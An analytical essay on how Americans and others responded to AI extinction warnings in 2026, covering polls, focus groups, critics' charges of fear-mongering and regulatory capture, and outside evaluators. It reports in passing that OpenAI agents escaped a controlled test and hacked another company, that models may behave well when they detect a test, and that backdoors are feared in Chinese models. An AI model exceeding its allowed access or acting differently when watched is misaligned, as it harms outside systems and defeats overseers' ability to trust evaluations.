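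The talk seems to have influenced newcomers most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This fits the idea that a first warning has more effect than later ones, but two experts are too few to show that informed people become less worried.

This is a weak design for measuring persuasion. There was no comparison group, some people may have felt they should give Soares the answer he wanted, and Soares helped evaluate his own talk. The audience was also unusually receptive. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who saw the same sentence in a July 2023 poll. The survey did not ask about any specific law.

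### Dial tests and forced choices

In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction to each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial-test focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In July the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

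By the second round, in August, more was known about an incident at OpenAI, Altman's company. Its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The second round's script also dropped a claim that AI was making people dumber, added one that it was dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The report includes no scores, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was or whether it was due to chance. Still, the result is a useful hint that a real event can persuade people who distrust a famous speaker.

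In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If other Americans are similar, campaigners may be able to win stated support for such policies without convincing people that AI could end humanity.

The choice of policy may matter more. Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters.

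| Proposed ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with safeguards | 38% | 47% |
| More powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| More powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The data-centre ban was worded identically in both pairings, so the 19-point fall came from the change in the alternative. But the safeguards combined job protections, such as retraining, with protection against extreme risks, and the results do not show which of the two people wanted. The poll did not test an extinction message either, but it suggests that a campaigner who frightens people and then proposes a ban could lose many of them to an opponent who proposes safeguards.

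The poll drew respondents from opt-in online panels, and its figures for smaller groups deserve some caution. It found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. Other pollsters found nearly the opposite. Gallup (2026) reported that negative views were especially common among adults under 30, of whom 47% thought AI did more harm than good.

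### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher, Coxon, publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay in favour of slowing AI development. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk also thought it was time to pace development.

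Amodei also worried about dangers more immediate than extinction. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that he feared a swarm of rogue AI models could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The reaction did not follow party lines. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, also called for federal action. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America should lead the AI race, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

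Politico commissioned a survey of 2,064 Americans on 13–15 September, and CBS News, Reuters/Ipsos, the Economist and Quinnipiac University published their own polls before the end of the month. By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown and greater oversight.

### How the questions differed

The polls gave very different impressions of how many people fear extinction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* took its headline from the Politico survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put 73% in its headline. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gave a figure of 33%, from an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. The table also includes Fox News' *Voters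 expect AI to transform our lives*, on a poll of registered voters taken about six months before the September warnings.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, 28 February–2 March | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
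| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Washington Post, October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

The same opinions can produce all of these answers. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI will kill everyone might tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and Politico that the risk is moderate, which would count her in both the 73% and the 63%. She might then tell ABC that the risk isn't high. Politico's 63% is particularly easy to misread because "moderate" was the most common answer within it.

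The polls differ less in the share of people who gave the strongest answers. About 37% of Americans told Politico that the risk was at least significant, 38% told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, and 33% told ABC that the risk was high. A reasonable estimate is that a little over a third of Americans regarded extinction as a serious danger that autumn, and that another group of similar size had some concern.

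People were more worried about other people using AI than about AI acting alone. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews on 16–18 September, found the same order. In the ABC poll, far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than of extinction. These polls and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that extinction warnings compete with AI dangers people already find more believable.

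Questions about slowing AI development produced an even wider range of answers:

- Politico gave people two options. One was that AI was already good enough, so developers should pause to reduce the risks. The other was that they should continue in order to gain significant benefits. The pause won by 48% to 31%.
- Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be a good or bad thing. About 55% called it good and 13% called it bad.
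- Quinnipiac offered four options for American companies. About 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

The Politico poll offered no suitable answer for people who want AI companies to slow down but keep working. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that this is the most common view, which would make Politico's 48% a poor measure of support for a complete pause. CBS News also found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, partly because most thought the United States needed it to compete with China.

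People can favour slower development without having a particular law in mind. The clearest September result on policy comes from a Quinnipiac poll, in which 86% said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development. Including a drawback like this in the question usually lowers support.

### Before and after the warnings

A poll taken after a warning shows little about the warning's effect unless the same pollster asked the same question beforehand. Two polls allow this comparison.

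Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of people thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was three points for the September poll, and if the August poll had a similar one, the margin for the change is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. The average fear appeal to the general population (d = 0.14) would have raised the figure from 36% to about 42%. The poll therefore can't show whether a month of extinction warnings had no effect or worked as well as an ordinary health message.

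Quinnipiac's figures are less encouraging for campaigners. In March, 55% of people said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In September, the figure was 53%, so opinion had soured before that month's warnings, and they did not make it worse on this question.

Views on the pace of AI are harder to compare because the figures come from different pollsters. In February, 63% of respondents in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) thought AI was moving too fast. A YouGov (2026) survey in early May found that 71% did. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published on 8 October, reports 64% from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

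Concern about the pace of AI could have risen, fallen or stayed the same between February and October, depending on how Pew's unsure respondents would have answered. The results look unchanged, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the three answers in the later report add up to 99%. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly.

None of these repeated questions mentions extinction. The warnings could have convinced many people that AI might end humanity without changing what they thought of its effect on their daily lives. The title of YouGov's report on a poll from 18–21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also suggests that opinions are changing on other questions.

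Support for regulation was already high before September. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. Both figures may be somewhat inflated, the second because people tend to agree with statements in polls. Even so, the case resembles the nuclear freeze, which most Americans already supported before *The Day After* appeared in 1983. The September warnings cannot have created the majorities for regulation and could have enlarged them only slightly.

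### Warnings and incidents in the same news

Even a large rise in concern would not have shown that the warnings worked, because people were also learning about AI systems that had already caused trouble. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's computers. Most people in the August focus groups had not heard about this, so many Americans may have learned of the break-in only in September, perhaps from the same reports that covered Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

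Someone who became worried after reading one of those reports may have been reacting to the resignation alone, to the break-in alone, or to both, with the break-in making the warning believable. All three explanations predict the same rise in the polls. Quinnipiac's introduction combined the two subjects when it described the poll as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

More resignations and essays might increase the worry if the warnings caused it, but if the incident did, worry would depend on whether AI systems kept misbehaving, which campaigners do not control. An incident is also evidence about the danger, so people who became more concerned after hearing about it may simply have been better informed.

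Comparing people who followed the news with people who did not would not solve the problem, because the two groups probably differed before September, just as people who bought tickets for climate films already cared more about the climate. Researchers would do better to randomly assign people to read an extinction warning, an account of the break-in, both or neither, and then ask them whether they support a specific law. If the warning raised support only when people also read about the break-in, the third explanation would be right.

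Competing news also makes a flat result hard to interpret. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have reassured some of his supporters while the warnings alarmed other people, leaving the average almost unchanged. Data centres had become a major issue in the November midterm campaign for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as electricity prices.

Concern about extinction from AI extends beyond the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that pollsters questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for the same Politico survey. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought this was almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports 51% support for a pause in Britain, the highest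 of the six, and 45% in Germany, the lowest.

A poll in Russia in early November found similar concern. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% of 1,800 people thought that fears of AI escaping human control were justified, and 31% thought they were exaggerated. These figures come from a single poll, so they cannot show how much of the concern was new.

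### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, similar shares of American liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, after three years of warnings, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The warnings may not explain the rise among liberals, because liberals became more negative about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports on a survey from June, three months before the September warnings. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% to 63%, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. From 2024 to 2026, the share of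 Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%. People who come to dislike AI because of its effect on jobs may also become more willing to believe that it could end humanity.

Trump's return to office is another plausible cause. Republicans may have grown more comfortable with a technology their president promotes, and Democrats more distrustful of it for the same reason. No poll has tested this explanation, but it fits Pew's finding that the views of moderates in both parties hardly changed.

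The size of the party gap depends on the question, as the September and October polls show. Politico grouped respondents by their 2024 presidential vote.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that it will | 72% | 61% |
| ABC/Washington Post | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |
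| Economist/YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The Economist/YouGov question covered AI risks in general, which may be one reason for its larger gap. CBS News concluded that views on AI did not closely follow party or age. In the Fox News poll in March, Republicans were among the people most worried that AI would take control of humans, with 58% extremely or very concerned, compared with 52% of all voters. Fox asked about control, not extinction, and conservatives may particularly dislike anything that threatens to control them. Republican concern may also have declined after March, but two polls with different questions cannot show that.

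Party differences over policy are often smaller than differences over the danger. In the June poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. But an off switch requires no sacrifice from ordinary voters, and the parties differed more over a pause. In Politico's poll, Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%.

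Rivalry with other countries may explain some of this reluctance. Nearly half of Trump voters told Politico that the United States should not fall behind on AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Some of the conservative men in the focus groups worried that the United States would regulate itself while China did not. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

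## The charge that AI warnings are used to steer opinion

Many critics of the September 2026 warnings accept that AI is dangerous in some ways, but object that companies and campaigners are using the danger to attract investment, control the debate, hold back competitors or give governments new powers. Evidence for one of these charges does little to support the others.

### Advertising the product

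In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks extinction warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". He jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle some work emails. He accepts that the risks may be real and that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising.

Ian Bremmer makes a more specific financial argument at GZERO Media. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public while spending enormous sums on data centres. Talk of all-powerful AI could excite investors, and a slower pace would suit companies that were struggling to finance and build those data centres. Bremmer thinks AI executives exaggerate real risks, some strategically and others without realising it.

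Serazio's own research complicates this charge. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If talk of extinction helped sell AI, at least some advertisers would probably hint at it. The warnings might still impress investors, but they also give investors a reason to stay away. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is only weak evidence of sincerity.

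Warnings are better evidence when the speaker gives something up to make them. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. *Doomsday tech*, an AFP news agency report published by Prothom Alo, says that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. But it also says that Anthropic dropped a pledge earlier in the year to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise take over.

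The advertising charge also does not explain why people outside the companies give similar warnings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP that a future AI could spread new diseases or trick people into starting a nuclear war. He stressed that existing systems could not do either, and that people misusing AI were probably the greater danger for the next year or two.

### Who gets to define the danger

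Philip Ball complains in Prospect that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He says journalists assumed that Coxon and Hubinger knew best because they build AI, and rarely asked where their beliefs came from. The linguist Emily Bender adds that reporters listen to people in the industry, whether hopeful or gloomy, and treat everyone else as a sceptic. This charge can be true even if nobody is lying, and Ball suspects that technology executives have come to believe their own myth.

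Ball points out that the warnings are old, citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This also counts against his argument, because the book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies may have amplified the idea that AI could end humanity but did not invent it.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that governments will regulate "a future fantasy" and neglect the technology people already use. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not make readers less worried about present harms. This answers part of Stilgoe's concern, but the experiments do not show how legislators divide their time.

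Ball's point about expertise is strongest on numerical estimates. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a personal judgement, and Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Reporters could reasonably have asked Hubinger how he arrived at his figure, but they would have been wrong to ignore him, because employees have used models that outsiders have not seen.

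### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. The best-known person to accuse Anthropic of this is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI "czar" until March 2026 and still advises him.

Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" in a May 2025 podcast, which Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes. But he thought that Anthropic was exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

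The usual argument is that large companies can afford regulation and small ones cannot. Suppose a compulsory safety audit costs $5 million a year. A company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that Amodei calls for audits in his essay but does not mention product liability, under which Anthropic would pay more if its products did more damage.

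Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has replied that simple rules could exempt start-ups. In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he compares transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. An exemption would largely answer the argument about cost. Townhall thinks the rules would then mainly hurt Meta, but by its own figures Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, so it could easily pay for an audit. A ban on releasing models for anyone to download would threaten Meta more.

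In September, Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post, in which he said that demanding regulation first would show the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already committed Anthropic to one unilateral step, admitting outside evaluators. He wanted government help with a joint slowdown because competitors who agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law.

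Honest safety advocates and a cartel could both want such an agreement, so the proposal alone does not reveal the motive. There is more evidence in details such as who would be exempt, who would choose the auditors and whether companies would remain liable for harm.

Capture can also happen when the danger is real. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares AI companies with the big Chicago meatpackers, who supported federal inspection in 1906 and persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for it. Yet the law followed Upton Sinclair's account of conditions in their plants, and the meat was unsafe even though the packers stood to gain from inspection.

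### Was Coxon's resignation coordinated?

Some critics go further and suggest the warnings were a planned campaign. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, notes that The Wall Street Journal published its story about Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation. The first three people to share his post with a comment worked for groups that advocate AI safety or study AI risk. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported some of these groups. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that a public relations firm sought interviews for Coxon.

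This is good evidence that Coxon or his supporters planned the publicity, but poor evidence that Anthropic directed it. The newsletter admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. People with a sincere warning also want newspapers to cover it.

The same fund recommended $1.635 million in 2025 for the AI Policy Institute, whose June poll found large majorities in favour of safety standards. That funding is a reason to look closely at how the institute worded its questions, even if it reported the answers accurately.

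OpenAI openly tried to turn political attention into law. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules. According to Malone News, the last section was headed "Use the window". Such an effort is ordinary lobbying unless the company misdescribes the danger or the law.

### Covid and emergency powers

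Michael Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) makes a fourth charge in its title. Lind argues against rushing into new regulation because, he says, existing laws can deal with the threats from AI with some changes. He also objects to treating AI as a single technology when its uses in medicine, commerce and war are so different.

Lind claims support from both Trump and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan wrote that AI companies are not exempt from existing law, but in the passage Lind quotes, she also says that officials "can and must" pursue new efforts while enforcing existing law. Existing law punishes most harm after it happens, which would be too late for extinction. Russell prefers licences like those for aviation and medicine, where regulators check for danger beforehand.

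Another weakness of the comparison with Covid is that governments were warning the public in 2020, whereas the loudest warnings in September 2026 came from company employees and executives. The American president, meanwhile, called fears about AI a hoax. To show that officials were repeating what they did in the pandemic, a critic would need evidence like the German interior ministry's paper, with its "desired shock effect".

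An essay in New Humanist makes a different argument, that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, then find that the powers remain after the fear fades. The essay recommends laws that legislators debate in public, limit in scope and can reverse. It argues that even the European Union's AI Act falls short of that standard, because no part of the act expires automatically.

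Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher outside the companies, gives the best reply in the same essay. He argues that the world had decades to respond to climate change and may not have as long with AI. If he is right, waiting also has risks, and careful drafting is better than delay.

Governments can also act suddenly without a public panic or a new law. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) describes a directive the Commerce Department issued in June 2026, three months before the September warnings. It barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models on national security grounds. Anthropic says it received about 90 minutes' notice and no specific explanation. It could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. A law that required the government to give reasons and allow appeals might have restrained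 it more than having no AI law did.

### What a financial interest shows

A financial interest makes a warning less informative because the speaker might have given it anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious. An independent scientist would warn about it 90% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it were not. After hearing the scientist's warning, the reader should raise the estimate to

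(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose a company that profits from alarm would warn 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise a reader's estimate of serious danger only from 20% to about 27%. If the company would warn 90% of the time in both cases, the estimate should stay at 20%. The company's interest can make its warning worthless as evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning.

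The same reasoning applies to people who say there is little to fear. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, a Croatian report from October 2025, says that Sacks and his investment fund had sold most of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings. But that July, the fund backed an AI start-up serving government contractors, which mentioned his White House role in its announcement. The investment is a reason to check what Sacks says about regulation, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

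### Official tests and outside evaluators

Most official work on AI addresses narrower questions than extinction. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests what models can do, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Companies publish risk reports and accounts of incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) welcomed White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

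Companies have also begun to give outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. METR is to examine the evidence and publish its conclusions.

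Several people say that this kind of work is designed to build support for restrictions. The most detailed accusation comes from the writer Kevin Bass (2026), who argues that the same donors fund METR and journalism about AI doom, and that they are "selling the problem, and then selling the solution". He says much of the money depends on Anthropic shares that the investor Dustin Moskovitz put into a foundation.

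The size of the holding is plausible. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate of up to 0.8% of Anthropic, and the company raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion:

0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion.

The rest of the case is less secure. Bass wrote that the evaluator, METR, was on Anthropic's payroll. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing. Protos did not verify Bass's claims. A donor's shares could make METR reluctant to harm Anthropic, which would give it a reason to play down the danger of Anthropic's models. The conflict of interest is therefore poor evidence of a plan to frighten people.

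SE Gyges (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many friends at AI companies and no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying for this itself, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

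Chinese state media make a similar charge against American officials. Gao and Huang (2026), in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, accuse the United States of using fear, uncertainty and doubt to turn the world against Chinese models. The Global Times, which published their article, has an obvious interest in making this charge, but American reporting partly supports it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but that nobody has produced solid evidence of any.

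The clearest example of an official inquiry that argues for restrictions also concerns China. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that companies can download and adapt. It describes how widely Americans use these models and recommends building an American alternative and punishing illicit copying. The committee's foreword compares the models to equipment from Huawei, which American networks later had to remove at great expense. The report openly argues for its policies, which have little to do with human extinction.

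### Two assessments and the five tests

The five tests from the intelligence cases can also help readers judge technical reports. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is a good official example because other people can test the same model. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. It also suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", but offers no direct evidence of one.

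CAISI's choice of tests gives critics a firmer basis. According to a Russian-language report on the evaluation, two of the nine tests were private, and these showed the largest gaps. On one, a cybersecurity test, the American model GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek about 32%. On a public test of scientific reasoning, DeepSeek was only one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping some tests private makes sense because developers may have trained their models on the public ones, but outsiders then have to take the most important results on trust.

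The table compares this evaluation with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which the company published with some passages removed.

| Test | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's risk report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | To measure ability, for a government that wants to beat China | To inform the public; Amodei later cited it in an essay calling for a slowdown |
| Caveats | Gives a margin of error for the overall score | Readers cannot see what the company removed |
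| Dissent | An independent index disagrees publicly | METR has reviewed several of these reports; some staff have voiced greater alarm |
| Checking | Anyone can download the model and run seven of the nine tests | Outsiders depend on METR and other evaluators |
| Revision | Too early to tell | Later reports can correct earlier ones, but it is too early to tell |

Readers can check CAISI's document more easily than Anthropic's, but neither makes them rely on an official's word as much as the British dossier on Iraq did. CAISI and its British counterpart have since tested a newer Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary results and shows 95% confidence intervals on its chart of attack skills.

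The comparison with intelligence fails in several ways. Analysts in 2002 were trying to establish whether Iraq had weapons, whereas Anthropic can change its model after discovering a problem. A risk report may therefore become less accurate because it prompted a fix. CAISI's evaluation measures ability, and a model's score on a cybersecurity test does not give the probability that AI will end humanity. Anthropic also controls both the danger and much of the evidence about it, while the dossier on Iraq's weapons came from outside Iraq.

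A model may behave well because it has detected a test, so a good result does not prove that the model is safe. Evaluators should allow for this, but if they treated every good result as proof of deception, they would repeat the mistake of officials who took empty Iraqi warehouses as evidence that weapons had been skilfully hidden.

### Steering towards reassurance

On 29 September, after weeks of warnings, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying this "should give people more confidence".

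The accord gave people some reason for confidence, because outside audits can find problems. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who also signed, called the accord only "a start". Anyone who described it as a guarantee of safety would leave out its caveats, just as politicians left out the caveats in alarming intelligence.

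Companies can also reassure the public by withholding information. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is correct, the public heard too little about the danger.

Trump also signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort to change how people talk about AI. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls it "just marketing". Climate researchers found that renaming a problem did little to change opinion, so the new name may not calm many people. It may even suit campaigners,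 who have used "superintelligence" for years to describe what they fear.

Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială* reports that Trump dismissed the warnings at the United Nations by comparing them to climate slogans. He claimed that the people who had predicted everyone would die within 12 years were now saying the same about AI, but gave no evidence about AI itself. He also said the planet had been cooling, which is false. The 12-year slogan had misrepresented the climate report, and eight years later Trump could easily use it to dismiss a different warning.

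Both sides have financial backers. By October 2025, technology companies had put more than $100 million into super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, to back candidates who favour the AI industry. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of that year, and OpenAI, Meta and Google each spent more. Townhall, which opposes AI regulation, says that Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. These figures cover different periods and activities, so they do not show which side spends more on persuading the public.

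Opponents of regulation also use fear. After Democrats won the November midterms, Sacks predicted that a federal AI department would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence". He describes a severe harm and implies that the remedy is to reject the department. His prediction needs evidence as much as Coxon's does. The risk of censorship deserves an answer, and one bipartisan proposal under negotiation would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court.
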